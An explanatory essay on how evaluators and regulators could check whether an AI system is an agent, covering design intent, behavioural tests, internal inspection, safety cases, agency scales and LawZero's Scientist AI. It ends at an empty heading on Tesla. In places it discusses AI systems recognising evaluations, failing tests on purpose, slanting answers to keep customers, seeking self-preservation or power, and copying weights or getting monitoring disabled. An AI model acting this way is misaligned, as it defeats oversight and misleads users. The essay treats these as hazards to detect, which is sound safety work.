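# Checking whether an AI system is an agent: design documents, behavioural tests and internal inspection as evidence for safety cases and regulators

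## Three ways to call an AI system an agent, and who needs the answer checked

An agent is roughly a system that pursues goals of its own accord, but researchers have used the word since the 1970s without agreeing on what it covers. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two current company definitions. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. This disagreement mattered less when "agent" was mainly a research label. Now some developers argue that a system is safe because it is not an agent, and some laws attach duties to systems that are. Such arguments and laws both need an agency criterion, which is a rule for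 deciding whether, or how far, a system counts as an agent, and a way to check the result.

### One forecasting model, three answers

Suppose a company trains a model to forecast events. A customer types a question, such as whether a certain port will reopen before June, and the model returns a probability. The company sells it as a tool, and the design documents describe it as one. A year later customers complain that the forecasts become outdated, so the engineers wrap the model in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The model can now search the web, read the results, search again, and keep notes for the next time someone asks about the port. The engineers have not changed its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes.

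The product is not an agent if we judge by the company's intentions, because the engineers wanted only fresher forecasts. It quite possibly is one if we judge by behaviour. When a search fails, the system rewords it, and when a news site blocks it, it finds the port authority's own bulletin instead. An observer can predict these detours well by assuming that the system is trying to get the forecast right, an assumption that would have been of little use a year earlier. Nobody can tell yet whether it is an agent by mechanism. The model may contain something like a goal that steers its choice of searches, or it may complete each step much as it would complete any other text, while the loop in the scaffold makes it look persistent. The weights have not changed, so any goal they hold now was already there when the product was plainly a "tool".

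The example is invented, but LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-leads, is developing a similar predictor called Scientist AI, which estimates how probable statements are. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such a system can forecast what agents will do without being an agent itself. Their argument does not cover changes like the forecasting company's upgrade, because their guarantees do not prevent anyone from making the predictor part of an agentic system. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described the aim as an AI with no memory and no state, and the company's upgrade adds both.

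### What each criterion rests on

Under a design-intent criterion, whether a system is an agent depends on what its builders meant it to do. People understand most artefacts this way. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) calls this habit the design stance. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

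Builders' purposes also help explain where a simple device gets its apparent goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to act differently. A thermostat is a borderline case. If the heater were altered to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

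Asking the designers is a sensible way to find out what a thermostat is for, but it is less reliable for a neural network, because engineers choose a training objective and a learning procedure and then take the network that training produces. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, calls the system "explicitly designed to be non-agentic" but also examines how it could still acquire agentic properties.

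A behavioural criterion judges a system by what it does across situations, whatever anyone intended. It usually rests on the intentional stance, which Dennett introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971) using the example of a chess computer. The best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program, so an opponent did better to ask which move was most rational, given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate. More generally, the predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By 1981 Dennett had concluded that any system for which this method gives many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense.

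Describing a system in terms of goals has to predict its behaviour better than a plainer description does. Otherwise even a lectern would qualify, since we could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett replies that this gives us no prediction about the lectern that we didn't already have. Saying that the original forecasting model "wants to be accurate" added almost nothing to saying that it "returns a probability", but after the upgrade the description in terms of goals predicts the model's detours.

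A harder objection is that the comparison depends on who is predicting. Martians who were good enough at physics could forecast human behaviour particle by particle, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Dennett thinks humans would still be believers. Adopting the stance is a free choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact, and the Martians would miss a real pattern because they would not see that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares of General Motors. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue instead that several readings of a system's goals can each predict well in their own context. A score for goal-directedness (the degree to which a system's choices are explained by its pursuing a stated goal) therefore describes the fit between the system and the observer's model of it. *Can AI systems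 have free will?* (2026), by contrast, treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents.

A safety reviewer can probably leave that dispute open. Two parties who agree in advance on the goal, the rival explanation and the test situations can both score the predictions and compare results. They have to name the rival explanation because a developer's engineers know the code and will often have a better non-agentic account of their product than any outsider could produce.

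Under a mechanistic criterion, whether a system is an agent depends on the internal processes that produce its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict version for optimisers, which it defines as systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

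Their maze example shows why the difference matters. If a system is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, its record fits two objectives equally well, reaching a door and reaching something red. These objectives would lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. A behavioural test could reveal which objective the system has, but only if the tester thinks of using blue doors.

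*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons to inspect a system's internals. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with a bad goal may behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that serves the goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular, because behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency and mimicry is mistaken for it.

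It is hard to know what to look for inside a system. Hubinger and colleagues admit that they do not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Rajcic and Søgaard note that two systems can pursue the same goal through radically different internal mechanisms, and that even a single system may contain several such mechanisms.

### Safety cases, and why a developer would argue "not an agent"

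A developer is most likely to make such a claim formally in a safety case. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines a safety case as a documented body of evidence which shows, by sound and persuasive reasoning, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear power, rail and offshore oil have long required safety cases, and they take a lot of work. Assessing the software in the computer-based protection system of Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it did.

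A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the consultancy that developed the notation, gives the example "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as a reliability report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part people most easily leave out. Claims can rest on sub-claims with their own evidence, forming a tree. Bishop and Bloomfield recommend giving an important claim two independent lines of support, so that it still has support if one is flawed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) also includes defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

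For the forecasting model, the top claim might be that the product is safe enough for insurers to use. One sub-claim would be that the model does not shade its forecasts to bring events about. As evidence, the company could offer training records showing that no reward ever depended on what happened after a forecast went out. The argument would be that training which never rewards influence gives a model no incentive to influence events.

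An obvious defeater is that the model learned from human writing, and people often slant their forecasts. Bengio and colleagues build their design around this problem. Their training data would record most text as "someone claimed X" rather than as X, so that the predictor treats people's goals as facts to explain and does not copy them. They specify what this conversion must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it, which a reviewer would note as a gap in the evidence.

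*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. For a weak model, the easiest argument is that it is incapable of serious harm. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepted that kind of argument about loss of control for the models of 2024, but expected that much more capable models might need a different one. One candidate is that the system has no goals of its own, though this is difficult to show. Bengio and colleagues, like many safety researchers, think that a sufficiently capable goal-directed system will tend to seek self-preservation and power whatever its final goal is, because both are useful for almost anything. A developer who can show that a system has no goals can therefore rule out all the hazards that come from this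 tendency.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the public summary of the Scientist AI argument, leaves out three other hazards: deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes, and larger agentic systems that someone builds on top of the predictor. Most of what would worry a reviewer of the upgraded forecasting product falls under the third.

### What a regulator needs, and five questions about checking

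A safety case covers one system in one setting, and its author can make it as long as necessary. A regulator has to write a rule that classifies systems in advance, including ones nobody has built yet, and that can withstand a challenge from a developer with its own experts. If the regulator sets no criterion, the forecasting company can choose its defence. It can produce the design documents, attribute the persistent searching to the scaffold, or point out that nobody has found a goal in the weights.

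The burden of proof can also shift. In a safety case, doubt counts against the developer. A regulator enforcing a rule may have to show that the system falls under it, in which case doubt helps the developer. The same inconclusive inspection of a model's internals could therefore cause both the developer's safety case and the regulator's enforcement action to fail.

A criterion is therefore only as useful to either party as it is verifiable. Verifiability is how well someone other than the claimant can check a claim, given their access, money and time, and their risk of being misled. It breaks down into five questions.

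1. What access does the check need? Reading a product brochure takes none, while inspecting a model's internal activity takes the weights or the developer's cooperation.
2. Can another party repeat the check and get the same answer?
3. Which situations does the result cover? Dennett's alarm clock is predictable from its design until someone pumps it full of liquid helium.
4. How easily can someone game it? The developer is one suspect. The model may be another, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.
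5. How long does the result stay valid?

It is easy to forget that a safety case can go out of date. Bishop and Bloomfield already called the safety case a living document, and one for an AI system goes out of date sooner. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products run on another company's model, which may change without notice. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for one year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, plus a set amount of further training. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new case.

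A scaffold can also quickly change whether a system counts as an agent. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, bases agency on affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A scaffold that gives a model web access adds affordances even if nothing else about the model changes.

The table gives first expectations for the three criteria. They are guesses from the reasoning above, for the evidence to confirm or overturn.

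| Question | Design-intent criterion | Behavioural criterion | Mechanistic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal documents, training records, staff | Permission to run the full system many times, scaffold included | Weights and internal activity |
| Repeatability | Others can reread the papers but cannot observe what people meant | Good, if version, settings and scoring are fixed | Good for the measurements, doubtful for what they mean |
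| Situations covered | Those the builders had in mind | Those in the test, and others only by inference | Possibly untested ones too, if the reading of the internals is right |
| Ease of gaming | High: the developer chooses the words | Moderate to high: the developer can train for the test, and the model may recognise it | Probably lower, but the least explored |
| Shelf life | Until the product drifts from its documents, which may go unnoticed | Until the model, scaffold or use changes | Until the weights change, though a new scaffold can alter what the findings imply |

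## Turning "this system is not an agent" into claims that can be tested

The claim "Our forecasting model is not an agent" is too vague to check. A reviewer who saw the upgraded product reword a failed search could call that a counterexample, and the developer could reply that it had meant the model, not the search loop. Before anyone gathers evidence, the developer therefore has to specify which system the claim covers, which goals it rules out, whether it is a yes-or-no claim or a matter of degree, and under what conditions of use it holds.

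### Stating the claim

A claim can cover the model alone, which in the forecasting company's case is a set of weights that turns a question into a probability. It can cover the model with its scaffold, including the search tool, the notes and the rule for when to stop searching. Or it can cover the deployed service, which adds the permissions, the staff who monitor it and whatever customers have connected to it. If an insurer writes software that cancels cargo policies whenever a forecast drops below 30%, the forecasts now have direct effects on the world, even though the company hasn't changed its model or scaffold.

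Evidence about one of these doesn't necessarily apply to another. Tests of the bare model cannot show what it will do with a search tool, and tests of the scaffolded product show what the combination does but not which part is responsible. To interpret the results, a reviewer therefore needs the exact version of the weights, the scaffold's code and the list of permissions.

The claim needs to name specific goals because "no goals at all" is nearly impossible to defend. Dennett's lectern example shows that people can attribute some goal to anything, and the forecasting product does pursue an accurate answer while it works on a question. An insurer wants to rule out something narrower, such as the product shading its forecasts to bring an event about or trying to keep itself running. Bengio and colleagues state their safety theorem for a harmful event that the designers specify in advance.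 One of their examples is the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. An evaluator can look for specific ways it might do this, such as copying its weights to an outside server or persuading operators to disable monitoring. Mathematical measures of goal-directedness also need a stated goal, and deciding how precisely to state it is a separate problem.

A yes-or-no claim is easier to write into a contract or a law, but one counterexample disproves it. A graded claim, such as "scores no higher than 2 out of 5 for persistence", suits properties that come in degrees, and a minor lapse does not necessarily disprove it. The claim needs a scale that other people can apply and a threshold that the developer sets before seeing the results.

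The conditions of use cover the inputs, the tools, the users, the length of a run and the monitoring. Bengio and colleagues leave out hostile queries and groups of interacting predictors, and they assume that withholding an answer is the safe option, which would be wrong for a service that warns ships about storms. The developer should also separate the conditions it enforces, for example by removing a tool, from those it mostly relies on customers to follow, such as a term of service that forbids them to automate their decisions.

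The company's claim might then read: "When insurers' staff ask version 3 of the forecasting model about ports and read the answers themselves, the model, running without search or notes, does not shift its probabilities to influence events or keep customers." This claim is much narrower than "not an agent", but someone could show it to be false.

### Why agency is easier to show than to exclude

Suppose a reviewer suspects that the model slants its answers to keep customers. She writes pairs of questions about settled facts, such as whether a port closed last Tuesday. Both questions in a pair contain the same evidence, but in one the customer says they would cancel their contract if the news were bad. If the model is consistently more reassuring in that version across 200 pairs, the reviewer has found a counterexample to the company's claim.

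Bengio and colleagues observe that intention is hard to be sure of but leaves a statistical signature, because the system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. "One clear instance" of goal pursuit therefore means one kind of situation in which this pattern repeats, not a single odd answer. The reviewer must also have ruled out chance and more mundane explanations, such as the possibility that mentioning a contract makes the model more polite in general.

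Now suppose all 200 pairs come out clean. One good demonstration can establish that a system pursues a goal, but the claim that it doesn't covers every relevant situation. Here that means every question the company's customers might ask, in every phrasing and with anything at stake. Clean results about cancelled contracts are no direct evidence about cases where the customer plans to replace the model with a rival's, and the number of trials limits what anyone can conclude even about cases like those tested.

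A developer can make a negative claim easier to support by reducing the situations it has to cover. If engineers remove a model's search tool, no question can lead the model to use it. This follows from how the product is built, so it doesn't need to be confirmed with behavioural tests. Nobody has an equally simple way to remove a goal from a model's weights.

The same problem affects graded claims. An evaluator can show that a system reaches at least level 3 for persistence by observing it persist once in the required way, but to show that it reaches at most level 2, she has to rule out such persistence in every situation. This matters for the scales that researchers have proposed, because they mostly designed them to show how agentic a system is, while a developer with a non-agency claim would use them to show that a system lacks agency.

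### Three scales

Bent begins with a yes-or-no test. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a measurable and lasting way, pursue goals through several steps of planning while adapting them to circumstances, and keep a representation of its environment between interactions. The original forecasting model fails because it keeps nothing between questions. The upgraded product is harder to classify. It plans its searches and keeps notes, but whether it changes its environment may depend on whether those notes count as part of that environment.

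Systems that pass get a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. A factory robot arm that recognises certain parts and picks them up from predefined places gets the threshold grade for environmental interaction. Bent calls the property "agenticness" to distinguish it from the philosophical idea of agency.

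These dimensions are hard to apply without measurements, so Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected existing metrics and benchmarks for each of them in a public compendium. One standard navigation metric gives a run zero if the system misses its destination. Otherwise, the run's score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that reaches its destination by a route twice as long as the shortest one gets 0.5, and the final score is the average over all runs. For tool use, one index gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities.

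Other people can repeat such measurements, which makes the compendium useful to a reviewer. But most of them measure how well a system performs a task it has been given. A high score for tool use doesn't show whose goal the system was pursuing. A low score is better evidence that the system is weak than that it is not an agent. Lassiter and Bent also find that evaluation is still limited or inconsistent in some areas.

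*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) comes closer to the idea of acting of one's own accord. Its seven dimensions cover thinking without a prompt, keeping a memory and identity over time, responding to surroundings, dealing with people, making things unasked, having a model of itself and forming its own goals. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 a system does nothing without direct input, at level 2 it follows rules or schedules, at level 3 it adapts to its surroundings, at level 4 it starts things from its own internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals.

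The rater scores every dimension twice, once for periods when someone is using the system (the active band) and once for periods when nobody is (the ambient band). To reach level 4 in the ambient band, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and watches whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. An assistant that sends a digest every morning on a timer stays at level 2.

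Presgraves scored six products and averaged the seven dimensions within each band.

| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent, a task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max, a task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri, Apple's assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 |

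The three task agents look much alike while they work, and everything they do between tasks comes from schedules or fixed cycles. ChatGPT has the lowest active average although, as Presgraves notes, the model inside it is highly capable. The score applies to the product, which mostly waits for user input. The same model could score differently in another scaffold.

The scores deserve little weight. Presgraves did the scoring alone and, as the paper discloses, is also the developer of Airi, the system that came top. Airi's scores rest on about eleven months of use, while the others come mainly from documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026. Airi also runs on a timer. Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time and that what Airi does with it comes from its internal state, but accepts that a rater who disagreed would cap the affected ambient scores at 2. If that applied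 to all six of Airi's ambient 4s, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14. Airi's high average therefore depends on a judgement about its internals, although the scale is meant to work without access to them.

The scoring rule also causes a problem when a developer argues that its system is not an agent. Raters award the highest level that the available evidence supports, so missing evidence lowers the score. That sensibly guards against a company that boasts about its product's autonomy, but it would reward a company that wants a low score and publishes little. A low ambient score also offers limited reassurance, since a coding agent that is inactive between tasks can still pursue a bad goal during one. The Idle-Gap Test is the part most worth borrowing. An outsider who controls the inputs and the scheduler can run it, although a week without activity does not prove that the system will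 stay inactive.

Presgraves warns that averaging the levels assumes that all the gaps between them are equal and that every dimension matters equally, which nobody has established. The Functional Intentionality Test, or FIT, which Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose as a guide to how much oversight a system needs, relies on exactly such an average. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose (P, behaviour organised around a stable objective), foresight (F, anticipating consequences), volition (V, starting actions beyond what the prompt asks for), temporal commitment (T, keeping to a plan over time and through disruptions) and coherence (C, consistency between means and ends). Then they take the mean:

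FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A score below 1.0 is level 0. Level 1 runs from 1.0 up to 2.0, level 2 from 2.0 up to 3.0, and level 3 from 3.0 up to 3.6. A score of 3.6 or more is level 4.

A product could score 4 for volition, 4 for temporal commitment and 1 for everything else. It would start work that nobody requested and return to it after every interruption, with hardly any grasp of the consequences. Another product could score 3 for coherence and 2 for everything else. Both average 2.2, which puts them on level 2, yet most people would want to watch the first much more closely. For products like it, with high volition and commitment but limited foresight, Chiappetta and Mahari suggest restricting long runs or self-started tool use. A regulator who saw only the level could not follow this advice, because it depends on the five separate scores.

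A one-point difference on a single dimension can also change a system's level. In the worked example, a hypothetical system that drafts contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, which puts it on level 3. If one evaluator gave it one point less on one dimension, it would score 2.8 and drop to level 2. Nobody has yet measured how often evaluators would agree. A developer could get the same drop by cutting whichever ability the system could most easily do without, such as memory, and leaving the more worrying ones unchanged.

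Chiappetta and Mahari call FIT "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". They describe its thresholds as provisional and warn that systems might behave differently during an evaluation. Until FIT is validated, a developer would do better to report the five scores separately and commit to a maximum for each score that matters to the safety argument.

### What LawZero claims for Scientist AI

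LawZero proposes Scientist AI as a non-agentic system, and its definition of a goal is precise enough to use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to match the frequencies in its data is not goal-directed, but it becomes so if its developers give one class twice the weight of another.

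The argument that Scientist AI would have no such preference rests mainly on its training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and its training objective is computed without interacting with the outside world, so training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Each well-posed question has one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system never has several correct answers to choose between based on their effects. The system also keeps no memory between questions in which it could store a long-term plan.

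The proposal allows for some exceptions. A question with contradictory premises has no single correct answer, and a real network will only approximate the correct answers it was meant to learn. Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but a forecast that the bank would survive might also have proved correct.

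Bengio and colleagues have since given a mathematical version of "no preference". Take any way of swapping future outcomes, written σ, that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities as they were. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y in context x. In other words, if two futures are equally likely beforehand and we exchange them throughout the question, the answer must not change.

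They illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The published forecast influences the next step so that any forecast between one quarter and three quarters is self-consistent. An unconstrained predictor could therefore steer the number to +5 without making a bad forecast. A consequence-invariant predictor could not, because any pull towards +5 on one side has to come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the number back to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition rules out many preferences but not all.

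Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process and not of the finished predictor, which may break it through ordinary lopsided errors. They also concede that the requirement is difficult to test or certify from outside behaviour. Their main theorem then limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose release, even behind a safety filter, raises the odds of the named harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering at all:

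probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors within any group of untrained predictors that fit the training objective about equally well, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the limit would be one in a million. But nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not alone show that R is small, so even this formal argument faces the difficulty of proving an absence.

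### The chess classifier that becomes a player

In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that the line between agents and non-agents was too sharp. Anyone could train a model to classify chess moves by quality, then turn it into a chess player by adding a few lines of code that play the top-rated move. The model would be the same, but people would now call its outputs "moves". If the same weights can be used in a classifier or a player, calling them non-agentic is not very informative.

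Another participant replied that a powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are selected to cause a particular outcome. Such outputs would have to change if people were going to respond to them differently. An honest predictor's answers depend only on what is true, so they should stay the same.

In the chess example, suppose the programmer rewires the code to play the second-rated move and tells the model so. A system that was trying to win would rate its best move second. A classifier would keep rating the best move first, and the program would start to lose. The classifier is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, even when the code plays its top-rated moves, because it would rate moves the same way whatever effect its ratings had. But the classifier and the code that plays its top-rated moves together play to win, so it makes sense for an opponent to treat the combination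 as a player.

The reply has limits. It leaves out self-fulfilling forecasts, where an honest answer depends on how people will respond. The participant who made it acknowledged that a scaffold with a feedback loop could in principle produce dangerous agency, as could training with long-term rewards, and that agency might arise by accident even in a system trained only to predict.

Chess is also an unusually easy case for the objection. A "good" move is one that helps to win, so the goal is already in the labels and the extra code only has to carry it out. A model that forecasts port closures has no such goal in its labels. To turn it into an agent, someone would have to supply a goal, repeatedly ask it what an agent with that goal would do next, and carry out the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this method and notes that a user might follow it without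 meaning to.

The objection therefore defeats the unqualified claim that a system is not an agent, but not a claim about the model alone. No theorem about training can show that nobody will add a scaffold to the predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, concludes that keeping scaffolds away is a governance commitment, not a property of the predictor.

### Four claims in place of one

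For a reviewer, "Scientist AI is non-agentic" could become these four claims:

1. **Training:** no training signal, including the choice between saved versions of the model, depended on what happened after the model released a prediction.
2. **Memory:** the model itself carries nothing over from one query to the next.
3. **Indifference to use:** when an answer cannot affect the event in question, the model gives the same probability whatever the user plans to do with it.
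4. **Deployment:** the released service takes no action on an answer without a person's approval, and it chooses or withholds answers only by written rules that an auditor has checked.

A single log entry could refute the training claim, but a reviewer would need the developer's full records to support it. Changes between versions are harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues allow a later training run to use the observed results of old predictions as ordinary evidence about the world. But if the company also kept whichever version persuaded the most customers to renew, it would be selecting versions for their consequences, even though each training run would appear to satisfy the claim when examined alone.

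An outsider can test the memory claim by asking the same question after different series of earlier questions. She should compare many answers, because Scientist AI may average over randomly sampled explanations, which would make its answers vary a little by chance. She also has to bypass the scaffold, which may pass the model a history of past queries.

Of the four claims, indifference to use comes closest to what people usually mean by having no agenda, and it is the hardest to support. Paired questions like those about cancelled contracts could refute it, but no number of them would prove it. The claim covers only events that the answer cannot affect, so honest answers do not count as failures when a forecast is self-fulfilling.

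The deployment claim combines Bengio and colleagues' demand for explicit, audited rules in the scaffold with a ban on automatic action, which answers the chess objection. A reviewer with access to the service's code and permissions could check this claim, but not what customers later do with the answers. The claim would be false of the upgraded forecasting product, which runs its searches without anyone's approval. The other three claims concern only the model, whose weights the engineers did not change. If those claims were true before the upgrade, they would still be true after it, and a reviewer who accepted them would learn nothing from them about the search loop.

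## Checking design documents and stated intentions

A reviewer who asks the forecasting company for evidence will probably get documents first, because they already exist and are easy to copy. Some record what people meant the product to do. Others, such as the list of tools the model may call, determine what it can do. A reviewer can confirm that list without trusting anyone, but nobody can inspect a company's aims directly.

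### What an auditor can ask for

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the company asked its engineers to build | Whether the trained model matches the request |
| Training objective, reward code and logs | What training rewarded, and which saved version the company kept | What the model learned in order to earn the reward |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question | What the company tells the model to do | Whether the model complies |
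| Tool permissions and scaffold code | Which actions the software allows | Why the model picks one allowed action over another |
| Internal messages | What staff believed, planned or worried about | Whether they were right, or what they discussed by phone |
| Marketing and manuals | What the company leads customers to expect | What the engineers meant, if the sales team wrote the text |

The records are most useful when compared with one another. Suppose the specification for the upgraded forecasting product describes a service that answers questions on request, but the system prompt tells the model to keep searching until it is confident, and an engineer has written to a colleague, "It filled in the port authority's contact form again. Do we want that?" The message gives the auditor a behaviour to reproduce and shows that the staff knew the specification was out of date, though it doesn't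 prove that the model has a goal. A specification written before training began is also better evidence of what the company wanted than one that its lawyers revised after a regulator wrote to them.

The forecasting company can hand over the training records because it trained its own model, but many companies build on a model that another company trained. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products and found that most run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A company that builds on another's model has the system prompt and the scaffold code, but not the training objective. What the model's maker publishes may not supply the missing information. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers' openness, found in its *Anthropic Transparency Report* that Anthropic's privacy documentation did not identify the specific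 data sources for Claude 4.

### Separating intentions from design features

"The forecasts are for information only" is a statement of intention. An auditor who accepts it is trusting the company, and it is hard to think of an observation that would clearly refute it. She can ask the company to back it up with checkable design features, which are properties of the built system that she can confirm whatever anyone intended. For example:

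- The service holds no password or access key for any customer's systems.
- The search tool fetches pages only from listed sites and cannot submit forms.
- The scaffold ends a run after 20 searches.
- The scaffold deletes the model's notes once it has delivered an answer.

To check these, she can read the code and configuration and then try the forbidden actions on the live service, because the name of a permission can mislead. For example, a "read-only" web tool can still send information out if the model can write text into the address it requests. She also has to make sure the live service runs the version she read, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the code.

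A system's design features limit what it can do but don't settle what its aims are. For example, a model with no tools could still slightly misstate a probability to keep a customer.

Products can be classified mostly by such features. To get into the index, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, and have write access to a computer. Staufer and colleagues judged whether a product was general-purpose by what it could do in practice, so they included Claude Code although Anthropic advertises it for coding. But because they worked from public information and ran no experiments, they often had to rely on developers' claims about the features too.

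### Why intentions are weak evidence about a trained model

A company that trains a model influences the weights only through the data, the training objective and the choice of which version to keep. Many sets of weights might score about equally well on the training examples, and the specification doesn't affect which of them training produces. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, where every door is red, a designer could sincerely intend to build a system that seeks doors and end up with one that seeks red things.

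Unwanted properties can also enter through data that looks harmless. Suppose the forecasting company pays insurance staff to rate the explanations of its forecasts, and the staff slightly prefer explanations that end with advice. After enough training on these ratings, the model recommends rerouting ships. An auditor would not learn of this change from the specification, which still describes a tool that informs, or from the training objective, "accurate and well explained". She might find the preference for advice in the ratings if she knew to look for it.

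Developers report unexpected capabilities in their models. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained its model Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws, and that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This shows that a developer's list of what it trained for can leave out something important about the resulting model. Capabilities are not goals, though, so the example doesn't show that goals also arise without explicit training.

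Conversely, a company may set out to build an autonomous trader and produce a system that stops at the first error message. The system would still count as an agent under a design-intent criterion.

Training records can still support a claim about what training rewarded, but inferring from this what the model is like requires separate evidence.

### A standard that makes intention decisive

Regulators of driving automation have already had to use a classification that depends on the maker's intention. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), usually called J3016, sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. A Level 3 feature does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 feature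 does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one city, and brings the car to a safe state by itself if something fails.

Under section 8.2 of the standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE International says this is because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level. The level instead corresponds to the manufacturer's "production design intent", meaning what the production version is intended to do. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature is still Level 5 if it meets a road it can't handle, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver sits ready to intervene.

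Relying on design intent works better for levels of driving automation than it would for goals. A level of driving automation is largely a division of work between the car and the person. If the manufacturer designs the feature so that the driver has to watch the road, that is the driver's job, even if the driver neglects it. A developer can't settle whether a model has goals by making a similar decision.

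J3016 is a shared vocabulary that imposes no requirements, but many American states have attached rules to its levels. Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that these laws cover Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. He calls this the Level 2 Loophole, because a company can avoid the rules by involving a person and declaring that person responsible. A Level 4 test car with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with an attentive owner are hard to tell apart, since the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer".

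### What Tesla told the regulator and the public

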